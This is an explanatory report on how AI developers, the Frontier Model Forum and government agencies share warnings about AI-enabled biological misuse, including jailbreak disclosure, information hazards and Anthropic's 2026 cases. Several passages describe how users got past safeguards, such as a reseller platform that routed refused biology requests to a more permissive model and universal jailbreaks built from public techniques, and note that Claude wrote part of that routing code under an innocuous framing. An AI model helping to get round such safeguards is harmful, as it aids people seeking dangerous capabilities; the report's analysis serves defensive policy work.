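# Sharing warnings about AI biological threats among developers and government agencies

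## Who learns of AI biological threats first, and who else needs to know?

General-purpose AI models can explain biology, help plan experiments and summarise the scientific literature. Most biological knowledge is dual use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm, such as to make a vaccine or a weapon. The worry is that a model could give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with an AI model than without it.

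Nobody knows how large the uplift is. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article from the Financial Times, that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk. The companies have also grown less sure how much risk their models pose. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests put the Claude models it released in 2025 well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but Anthropic no longer offers that assurance for its newest models.

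Different organizations see different signs of a threat. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models and can often see what users ask of them. Police and intelligence services know about people who have never opened an account with a developer under their own name. DNA synthesis firms, which make DNA to order, know who is buying it. Any of these organizations may find something that another could do more about. Onward sharing means passing a confidential finding from its first recipient to another company or agency. The originator is the company or agency that produced the finding and first decided who may see it.

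### Four kinds of finding

A capability of concern is a model ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop biological weapons. The term appears in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer's own testers usually find such an ability first, often before release. Outside evaluators hired by the developer, such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, may learn of it at the same time, as may a government body with access to the model, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

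These testers rarely have proof of a threat. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the Financial Times that nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio added that laboratory experiments are slow and expensive. The finding is therefore usually a judgement that a model may have gained a dangerous ability, and a second developer with a similar model can help to confirm or refute it. That developer can rerun its own tests with that ability in mind, and delay a release or tighten its safeguards if the result is worrying. An agency can reconsider which groups might be able to mount an attack. A DNA synthesis firm can check certain orders and customers more closely.

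A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The person who devised it knows of it first. The developer hears early if that person is on its red team (staff or contractors who attack a model to find its weaknesses) or is an outside researcher hoping for a reward. If the person is a malicious user, the developer may find out much later from its monitoring, or never. Other developers can try the same input on their own models and fix what fails. Companies that host models, and resellers that offer access to them, can add filters. These filters matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot repair copies on other people's machines. A DNA synthesis firm has no use for the input, and an agency has little, though the agency may want to know that a safeguard it relied on had failed, and for how long.

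Developers find suspected actors by reviewing activity on their own platforms. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* page describes a process that is probably typical of large developers: staff detect worrying activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned "when relevant". In September 2026, Google disclosed that someone had asked its Gemini model for instructions for making biological weapons, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes Anthropic's claim that AI providers gain "threat-relevant visibility" that even governments lack.

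The claim is flattering to the company that makes it, but it is plausible within limits. A developer can read the conversation but cannot see whether the user has a laboratory, materials or any wish to hurt people, and with dual-use research the conversation alone seldom settles the matter. Anthropic described the people in its 2026 biological cases as working scientists and did not assert that they meant harm. Police can find out more by visiting, or by obtaining records that a company has no right to demand. Other developers can look for the same person or pattern of requests. A DNA synthesis firm can hold an order while it checks the customer, and a reseller can close the account of a customer whose identity only the reseller knows.

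A government agency may be the first to learn that a group wants a biological weapon and is using AI to get one. The information could come from an informant, an intercepted message, an arrest or a foreign partner, and an AI company would have no way of knowing it. If the agency shared an alias, an email address or a description of how the group works, the company could search its records, close the group's accounts and preserve the evidence. A DNA synthesis firm could watch for the same name among its customers. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary on promises that companies made in 2023, cites the White House adviser Anne Neuberger as saying that the US government had already briefed leading AI companies, though on cybersecurity and not on biology. Anthropic now lists "intelligence partners" among the sources of its leads.

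### Why the first recipient is often not enough

Banning an account does not change its holder's intentions. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a service that resold access to AI models sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator was back on Claude within days of being banned. According to the Financial Times, University of Cambridge researchers described in July 2026 how militants of the armed group Boko Haram had used tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The uses ranged from propaganda to explosive devices, though the article mentions no biological ones. When people use several companies' models, each company sees only its own portion of the activity, which may look harmless without the rest.

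Resellers further reduce the share of a user's activity that each developer sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google investigated a criminal toolkit advertised as a privately hosted AI and found that it ran on several companies' commercial products, including Gemini. That case involved cybercrime, but if someone seeking a biological weapon used a similar service, each developer would see only part of that person's activity, mixed in with the reseller's other traffic.

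A jailbreak that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's, because developers train their models on overlapping text and with similar methods. But it may fail completely, and a developer that has heard only that a competitor "had a problem" needs the jailbreak itself to test which is true.

Some threats can also be identified only by combining information from different parties. Suppose an agency knows a man's real name and that he has been asking about a particular kind of weapon. A developer has his account, which is under an invented name, with a payment record and forty worrying conversations. The agency may withhold what it knows to protect a secret source, and the developer may withhold what it knows to protect the user's privacy. Both may be acting properly, but neither can connect the man to the account, and he carries on.

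Still, not every finding should go to everyone, because a recipient who cannot act on a warning only adds to the risk that it will leak.

### When the warning is itself a danger

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of its examples is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when its members will be home. The neighbours may know both facts without causing harm, so the risk depends on who else knows them.

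An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a danger, even without giving details or when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many options to sort through, and a pointer to a promising one shortens the search. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention to a danger. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright that he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His paper catalogues the harms information can do, which gives people who handle warnings a vocabulary for them, but it deliberately leaves aside how common those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information.

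Deciding how much to share is hard because the detail that makes a warning useful may also make it dangerous. For example, a lock manufacturer might discover that one of its locks opens without a key. If it announces only that some locks are weak, owners can't act on the warning, and a few burglars may start experimenting. If it names the model, owners can replace the lock, but burglars know which doors to try. If it describes the trick, other manufacturers can check their own products, but a leaked notice would show burglars how to open the lock.

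The risk of sharing a warning is clearest with a jailbreak, because the most useful thing to send another developer is the working input, which an attacker could also use. For a capability of concern, the recipient would like to know which task the model performed and how well, but an account precise enough to reproduce the test may also show a malicious reader where to look. Sharing the names of suspected actors carries a different risk, because it could ruin an innocent scientist or alert a guilty person to an investigation. Sharing intelligence can expose the informant who supplied it.

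Vague warnings also cause problems. The Frontier Model Forum warns against burying participants in information that lacks context, priority or clear relevance to their decisions. People who receive many such notices will presumably stop reading them. Giving recipients different amounts of detail would help, since they need different things. A DNA synthesis firm, for example, can check a customer without learning anything about what that customer asked a model.

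### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use three terms interchangeably for what happens after a finding. The Forum's brief, which dates from May 2026, separates them.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Several directions at once | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
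| Who takes part | Developers, researchers, governments | Companies, regulators, oversight bodies | The affected company's teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Keeping authorities informed and able to oversee | Containing the harm and recovering from it |

Sharing is usually voluntary, while a duty to report generally comes from a law, a regulation or an order. One event can call for response, reporting and sharing. When a developer finds a user who seems to be working towards a weapon, it responds by closing the account and preserving the records, reports by notifying the authority that the law names, and shares by telling other developers what the pattern of requests looked like. Sharing can continue for months after the other two are over. Each has its own deadline and needs its own level of detail.

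The Forum's argument for keeping information sharing separate from required reporting rests mostly on incentives. It reasons that companies share candidly when they trust one another and stop if they expect a penalty, lawsuit or commercial loss. If taking part in a sharing forum could trigger a legal duty to report, members would say less there. Near-misses and odd signals that fall below the threshold for a formal report would then go unshared, although these are often the early warnings. The Forum also points out that requiring companies to report does not give anyone the ability to act on the reports.

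These points are reasonable, but they come from an association of the companies that would have to report, which has an interest in keeping the requirements narrow. The near-miss argument holds up regardless of who makes it. Its weakness is that a voluntary channel lets a member that makes a finding stay silent, and the Forum's brief proposes nothing for that case. Advocates of mandatory reporting can fairly answer that reporting a serious biological finding should not depend on a company's willingness. The two positions are compatible if the law requires reporting above a high, precise threshold and leaves the rest to voluntary exchange, which is roughly the Forum's position. The two sides would then still have to settle where to set the threshold.

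### The promises of 2023

AI companies publicly committed to sharing such findings on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release for risks that included biosecurity, and to share information across the industry and with governments, including on attempts to get around safeguards. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a longer text from that September, when eight more companies signed, adds "dangerous or emergent capabilities" to the list. Companies were to found or join a forum for sharing this information, within the limits of privacy law and their contracts. The text does not commit any agency to warn the companies in return.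 Five days after the July announcement, four of the seven launched the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint statement, which Anthropic (2023) published, they committed to establish "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others, following the practice of responsible disclosure in cybersecurity.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, had kept the commitment to share information. It relied on what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and scored them on four yes-or-no indicators. All sixteen earned the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies. Seven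 took part in a forum that was shown to share information about risks, which for most of them was the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these figures need careful reading. The companies had never promised to publish what they shared, and a confidential warning that worked as intended would leave no public trace, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The scores could also be too generous. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the government point through memoranda that let the institute examine their models, but this access does not show that any warning about biology was ever shared. A journalist at MIT Technology Review had put the question to the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she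 too found less progress on sharing than on technical measures such as red-teaming.

In March 2025, after the period the researchers scored, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share certain safety information with one another. Fourteen months later, the Forum still said it was working to explore sharing with government partners.

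## What may Frontier Model Forum members share with each other?

The Frontier Model Forum has never published the agreement its members signed in March 2025. Outsiders know it through a few short documents written by the Forum, beginning with the announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. These documents are good evidence of what the Forum intended but weak evidence of how well the arrangement works.

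All six members have signed the agreement, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement that the Forum's executive director gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June. He called it a "side agreement", which suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership. Taking part is voluntary. The Forum says the agreement enables signatories to share information, and it has published nothing to suggest that they must disclose any particular finding. As far as outsiders can tell, a developer that discovered a dangerous biological ability in its own model could tell nobody and still comply with the agreement. The agreement gives members a list of subjects that their staff may discuss with competitors, some legal protection when they do, and a private channel for those discussions.

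The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and clearly intend to contribute. Several companies whose models matter for biological misuse are not members, including SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, whose tools Boko Haram militants used alongside those of Forum members. No government agency or DNA synthesis firm is a member either. Amazon and Microsoft are members, and both sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, so a warning can at least reach two large hosts. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of about $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

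### Three categories of information

Information that Frontier Model Forum members share under their agreement must relate to vulnerabilities, threats or capabilities of concern. The agreement is also limited to risks particular to frontier AI, so a tip about a suspected poisoner whose only link to AI was a chatbot subscription would presumably not qualify.

Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise the safety, security or intended functioning of a frontier model. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks and other inputs crafted to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. The obvious example here is a jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about biological weapons. A filter that misses some of the biological requests it should catch would also count. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI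 Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said that members may share "artifacts" as well as information. These artifacts seem to include working jailbreaks.

Capabilities of concern include those related to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could use this category to tell the others that its newest model had done unexpectedly well on tests of practical biology. This is probably the hardest category to use, because competitors would learn how strong the model is, perhaps before its release, and a regulator or plaintiff might later ask to see the written record. The Forum has not said how confident a developer should be before sharing a concern, or whether members may share concerns about someone else's model, such as one whose weights anyone can download.

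Threats differ from the other categories because the Forum defines them as threats "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". Its examples are potential threat actors, attack vectors (the routes that an attacker takes) and cyber-threat indicators, such as an internet address linked to earlier attacks. The definition comes from computer security, where the threat is to the defender's own system, whereas someone who wants a model's help to hurt people is threatening those people.

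### Does a user seeking biological help fit?

As worded, the published categories do not cover a man who opens a paid account and openly asks for help with a biological weapon, if the model refuses. He has not broken into or manipulated anything. The safeguards worked, so there is no vulnerability to share, and a refusal reveals little about what the model can do. Other developers would still badly want to know about him, because he is likely to try their models next.

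If he gets his answer through a jailbreak, he has manipulated the model. A member could then share the input as a vulnerability. It could probably also share some details about him as a threat, since the Forum's examples of threats include potential threat actors. If he uses a stolen account, his access is unauthorized. Access is probably also unauthorized for someone who comes back under a new name after a ban, as the reseller in Anthropic's case did.

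The hardest case is a user who asks many ordinary scientific questions that break no rules individually but look worrying together. Whether the user manipulated the model depends on whether they hid their purpose, and the developer may not know what that purpose was. Such cases are likely to be common in biology, where so much knowledge is dual use.

Several facts support a broader reading of the category. The Forum requires only that information "relate to" a category, which is a loose test. Before the agreement existed, the Forum passed on lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which are largely about people who misuse models. Meserole told Congress that the private channel carries "threat intelligence" and did not mention the narrower definition. The Forum's permitted uses include profiling threat actors and detecting "potential misuse", neither of which would make much sense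 if members could share only news of attacks on models.

However, the Forum has not widened the definition despite several chances to do so. The same words appear in the 2025 announcement, the May 2026 brief and the Forum's standing page about the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*. The February 2026 update paraphrases them and is, if anything, narrower, describing threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them. The signed text may contain a fuller definition, and members may interpret it liberally among themselves. But a cautious company lawyer would have good grounds to object to sending a competitor the details of a user who merely asked a model questions. Adding a few words about people who use a model to prepare large-scale harm would settle the question.

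The Frontier Model Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow. It argues that well-defined categories bring together the teams building technical fixes and give them the information they need, which keeps them taking part. This makes sense for jailbreaks, where an engineer at one company can fix a flaw that an engineer at another has found. A narrow scope works less well for warnings about a suspicious person, because the useful response may come from an investigator or the police.

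### Nine permitted uses

The May 2026 brief lists nine things a recipient may do with what it learns. The examples in the table below are illustrative and do not come from the Forum.

| Permitted use | What a recipient could do with a biological warning |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Look for a pattern of requests that another member described, and build a profile of whoever is behind it |
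| Safe development of models | Train a model to refuse a reported jailbreak, using artificial variations of it |
| Incident response | Decide in advance what staff should do if the same misuse appears |
| Model evaluations | Add the reported ability or jailbreak to the tests a model must go through |
| Safeguards | Adjust filters so that they stop the reported input |
| Safety research | Study why the same weakness appears in several models |
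| Safety guidance development | Change internal rules on when a model needs stronger protection |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag accounts that behave in the way described |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check the company's own systems for the same flaw |

The uses overlap a good deal. A company that receives a jailbreak could test for it, filter it, train against it and watch for it, and each step falls under a different heading. Most entries also carry a restriction, such as "solely for safety and security purposes". Together, the uses cover nearly everything a safety team would want to do inside its own company.

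Members may not use shared information commercially. If one developer learns that another's unreleased model has become unusually good at biology, it may use the news to test its own model more carefully, but not to plan a rival product, train for the same ability or win over customers. This rule is hard to enforce because an executive who has heard that something is possible cannot forget it, and the fact that a competitor achieved a result is often the most valuable thing to know about it. Limiting the discussion to safety staff helps. The Forum has not said whether anyone checks how recipients use the information or what happens to a member that breaks the rule.

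The nine uses also don't include passing a warning to anyone outside the group, such as a government agency, the police or a DNA synthesis firm. The entry on incident response covers plans that a company makes beforehand. The entry on safety research mentions enabling independent evaluations, which might allow sharing with an outside testing firm but probably not with the police. Under the published terms, then, a recipient may not pass a warning to non-members on its own initiative.

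The effect is close to originator control, a rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the originator's consent. The Forum has not said whether the agreement contains such a rule, or an exception for emergencies or for disclosures that the law requires. One developer might describe a jailbreak and the user behind it, and a second might then search its own records, find the same user and read something much more alarming. The second developer could report its own records, subject to privacy law, but the police would want to know why it searched them, and the reason came from the channel. A well-drafted agreement would cover this case, and the Forum's may. The Forum's point that companies share less when they fear a penalty supports the restriction, but much less strongly when the information is about a dangerous customer.

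### The legal and technical arrangements

Before the agreement, the Forum's staff spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could share and to set up legal protections. The Forum says the resulting legal and technical infrastructure allows secure, confidential exchange, protects intellectual property, and complies with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It has also written protocols and policies for each of the three categories.

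Little else is public. Outsiders do not know which staff at each company can open a warning, whether the Forum's own employees read what passes through, whether a member can send something to two others and leave out the remaining three, or how long recipients keep the information. The published descriptions also don't cover user privacy, which matters much more for a warning about a person than for a jailbreak.

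The Forum also has not published any deadlines or levels of urgency. News that someone appears to be close to making a weapon cannot wait until next week's meeting the way a collection of jailbreaks can. The public documents do not show whether the channel has an out-of-hours contact or a way to mark a message as urgent.

In slides for a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Frontier Model Forum said that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Telling other members about a finding therefore does not notify the government, and a member must separately make any report the law requires.

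### What members have shared

Sharing began on a small scale before the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum says it briefed members on lessons from one another's publications, including OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. In both cases, it helped notify researchers who did similar work at the other firms. Because the companies had already published this material, the exercise didn't test whether they would trust one another with secrets. It mostly showed that the Forum could reach the right person at each company, which is useful because a warning sent to a general inbox may sit there for days.

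Eleven months after the agreement, the Forum reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information". It gave security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. "Covered information" also includes threats and capabilities of concern, so the statement, read literally, means that members had shared those too, but the Forum gave no example of either.

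The most relevant result for biology concerns dual-use prompts, which either a scientist or an attacker might send. The Forum used the agreement to develop documents on emerging practice for how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for evaluating models. A model needs to answer enough of these prompts to be useful to biologists without helping attackers. No company can solve this problem well alone, because an attacker refused by one company's model can get the answer from another's. Agreeing roughly which prompts to refuse, and testing models against the same examples, could do more good than a one-off warning. The Forum intended to say more about these resources later in 2026, but it does not seem to have published a fuller account of the biological ones.

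The Forum plans to use the channel to share tools and datasets whose information hazards make them too sensitive to publish. Its work outside the agreement suggests what these might include. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum manages, paid for two sets of biological test questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical problems in virus research and is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The second set, from the research firm Nemesys Insights, has about 1,000 prompts related to biological threats and was still awaiting an information hazard review before release when the annual report came out. The Forum also runs a working group in which members meet outside biosafety experts, and it has proposed sorting the results of biological tests into three tiers, to be published, limited to trusted experts or kept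 private.

By May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say what had improved, at which companies, or how it knew. Its public documents do not give the number of warnings shared, how long a warning takes to arrive, or any example of a biological finding that passed from one member to another. Such a case may have been kept confidential, but outsiders cannot tell how much members use the channel. The Forum could publish the number of items shared each year in each category, and the typical delay, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

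The Forum's most recent step is a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for comparing jailbreaks. It released the draft in November 2026 for public comment until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. An assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three on four questions: how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The combined rating runs from low to critical. The gain in ability counts most, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating however easy it is to use or discover. The Forum advises against relying on the method while it is still a draft.

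A common scale would help members decide which warnings to read first, but the draft covers only cyberattacks. Extending it to biology would be difficult because, to score how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, an assessor must know what the attacker could do without the model. For cybercrime, assessors can consult prices on illicit markets. In biology, scientists still disagree about how much the models help, if at all, so two honest assessors might score the same jailbreak at opposite ends of the scale.

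The number of jailbreaks is another difficulty. The August 2026 AI Frontiers article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its writers that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A universal jailbreak works consistently across many kinds of harmful request, and the researcher built these by combining simple, public techniques. If outsiders can find so many, no shared collection will be complete. Many of the people who find jailbreaks also work outside the six companies, and the agreement does not let them share directly. Their findings reach the channel only if a member receives them and chooses to pass them on.

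### From jailbreaks to model copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect what they call adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale, against the developer's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

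Distillation matters for biology because the student model can pick up the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole made this point to Congress about cyberattacks, and added that once someone openly releases such a copy, anyone can misuse it without worrying that safeguards will interfere. US developers have made the same argument about models that would no longer refuse to help create a deadly pathogen. The concern is fair, though the companies have not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depends on copying. The companies also have strong commercial motives. US officials estimate that unauthorized distillation causes billions of dollars a year in lost profit, according to a person familiar with the estimate.

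The effort against model copying shows that competitors will share information about particular users when they have enough reason to. Someone who copies a model typically does it through accounts on the developer's service, and to catch him the companies have to tell each other which accounts are sending suspicious volumes of requests. Catching someone who seeks help with a biological weapon would require a similar exchange. If members count copying as a threat under the agreement because access in breach of the terms of service is "unauthorized", then a user who breaks the same terms by asking for help with a weapon should presumably count too. It is unclear from press accounts which category the companies rely on, or whether they share this information under the 2025 agreement at all.

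Even with billions of dollars at stake in this case, the companies were sharing less than they wanted because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. They have less commercial incentive to share biological warnings, since a company makes no money by helping to stop an attacker on a rival's platform.

### Companies outside the Forum

For biological misuse, the most important gap in sharing is between members and non-members, because a determined user can move to a developer that has not been warned. The Forum recognized this in February 2026, when it announced plans to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also hoped to build further channels with governments and others as needed.

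As of December 2026 there was no public sign that any non-member had joined the information-sharing agreement, and the Forum had not named a candidate or a date. In May 2026 the Forum described the sharing among its own members as the pilot and said it was working to extend the arrangement to other frontier developers. A month later Meserole told Congress that all the Forum's members were party to the agreement, and mentioned no one else. In June the standing page listed three updates on information sharing, none of which reported an outside participant. Anyone could comment on the jailbreak rating draft, but commenting did not give access to confidential warnings.

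The pilot may have started quietly. If it has not, several obstacles could explain the delay. A new participant would need to accept the limits on use and persuade six competitors that it could keep a secret. Export controls and the dispute over copying would make joining harder for a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, since some members regard it as one of the threats. Yet the developers that are hardest to admit may be the ones an attacker would turn to after members' models had refused to help.

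On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been cooperating on safety with two other Forum members, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared this to airlines helping one another on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although a bipartisan Senate bill would have given companies a narrow one that covered biological threats. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* summarized reporting that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development.

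The Greek news site Newsbeast reported in *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that the companies had published no joint text on the scope, length or aims of their talks, and had not announced whether they would exchange safety test results. Such talks could do most to reduce biological risk if the companies exchanged those results, because one developer would then know that another's model had crossed a worrying threshold. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would still have to learn of it some other way.

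The same three companies were planning their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they intended to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Setting standards is different from passing on warnings, since a company could meet every standard for testing its models without telling its competitors the results.

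### How outsiders rate the promises

The agreement did not yet exist when Wang and colleagues finished scoring companies' promises to share. If they scored its signatories again in the same way, those companies would easily earn the points for joining a forum and sharing with other companies, because the Forum has announced that its members do both. A company can therefore get full marks on this measure by signing.

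A second assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median score for governance, which includes transparency, was 20%.

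These scores cover far more than sharing, and they measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practice. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and often left unclear who had the final say. A promise to warn others "where appropriate" is vague in the same way. When a test produces an alarming biological result shortly before a release, someone has to decide whether a warning is appropriate, and under a voluntary agreement that person works for the company with the most to lose by sending it.

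## What happened when a company reported suspected biological misuse to others?

Companies rarely describe the biological warnings they pass on, but Anthropic briefly mentioned one in a threat report published on 10 September 2026. The report covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of a biological weapon. It mentions passing on a warning in only one of these cases. It identifies the recipients just as "affected AI labs and government authorities".

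### Five cases and no proof of intent

Every case had an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Case | What the user wanted from Claude | Innocent reading | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus platform | Help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more harmful | The work could lead to vaccines, and the applicants seemed to be civilians | The research was to take place at a military institute |
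| Bird flu | Help over several weeks with planning studies, analysing data and writing up | The work could help scientists recognize a dangerous natural strain early | It could also produce a strain able to cause a pandemic |
| One-hour grant | A complete grant application on another group of viruses | The plan was to weaken a virus | The same knowledge could help someone strengthen one, and the laboratory had links to a state |
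| Venoms | A catalogue of animal venoms and software for designing related molecules | The stated goal was painkillers and other medicines | Some of the molecules could incapacitate people |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of several toxins, and help with progress reports | Most of the targets had a medical rationale | The researcher told Claude to keep the reports vague about what the substances were |

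Anthropic argues that openly malicious people are usually amateurs, because a careful person would present the work as ordinary research. The scientists doing the work may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. A company that read everything such a scientist typed would find no harmful intent.

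Developers cannot get most of the evidence that could show whether a suspected case is tied to a state weapons programme. *Anthropic Park 2*, one of Wain-Hobson's weekly essays on risky virus research, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that nobody could tell from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to such a programme. Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country has an active programme. Anthropic had some of this evidence for some of the cases. An intelligence agency could have much more, which is a good reason for developers to report cases to one.

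Wain-Hobson thinks the commentators missed the obvious point that the users in all five cases hid who they were, and he doubts that conscientious scientists behave that way. But all five cases came from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, so anyone there had to disguise their location to use Claude for any purpose. This makes the concealment weaker evidence than it looks. The regional block doesn't explain why the progress reports in the toxin case were vague about the substances being studied, though a researcher might want to protect unpublished results.

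In the bird flu case, the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical. It judged that the plan was in its very early phases but inferred from some of the data that the group probably had the virus in its laboratory. In the one-hour grant case, one of Anthropic's strongest models wrote the whole application. The company banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it didn't have to decide whether the science was dangerous.

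Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. These results probably reflect analysts' daily work better than the five cases, which the company chose because they were unusual.

### From a blocked request to a warning

The virus platform case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. As far as Anthropic could tell, the filter had blocked every related exchange, but the company's staff looked further because the application involved both a worrying kind of research and a military institute.

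They found that the request had come from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised its customers' locations and hid the content of their requests. Its developers also used Claude to help build the platform, through accounts they had obtained from unofficial resellers, where they described the scientists as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals. To keep those customers happy, they had built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

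That discovery made the finding relevant to other companies. Before it, Anthropic had only one refused request, which a cautious lawyer might have thought too minor to share. Now it had evidence that a rival's model was receiving the requests its own model refused, and the rival may not have known.

Anthropic finished the investigation in the same month. It banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the traffic, and shared its findings with government authorities and the affected labs. The public learned of the case about four months later, so the recipients had time to act before the operator could read about the investigation.

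The operator was back on Claude within days. Within weeks, work on the platform was continuing through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partner companies that provide access to it. The developer then extended the earlier arrangement to send biology requests to other, more permissive models, and checked before release that these requests no longer reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the task in innocuous terms. The virus research also continued. Claude gave editorial help with its results, and Anthropic concluded that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

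Anthropic says it is still banning accounts it connects with the platform. It does not say whether it sent the recipients an update after the operator returned, although it learned more about the research from the later activity than from its original investigation.

### What happened to the warning

The operator returned, so closing accounts worked only briefly. The return is much weaker evidence about whether the warning worked, since the warning was meant to let other organizations act on what Anthropic had seen. The only result Anthropic describes is that it and unnamed partners removed the disguised networks. Nobody has published what the labs or the authorities did in response.

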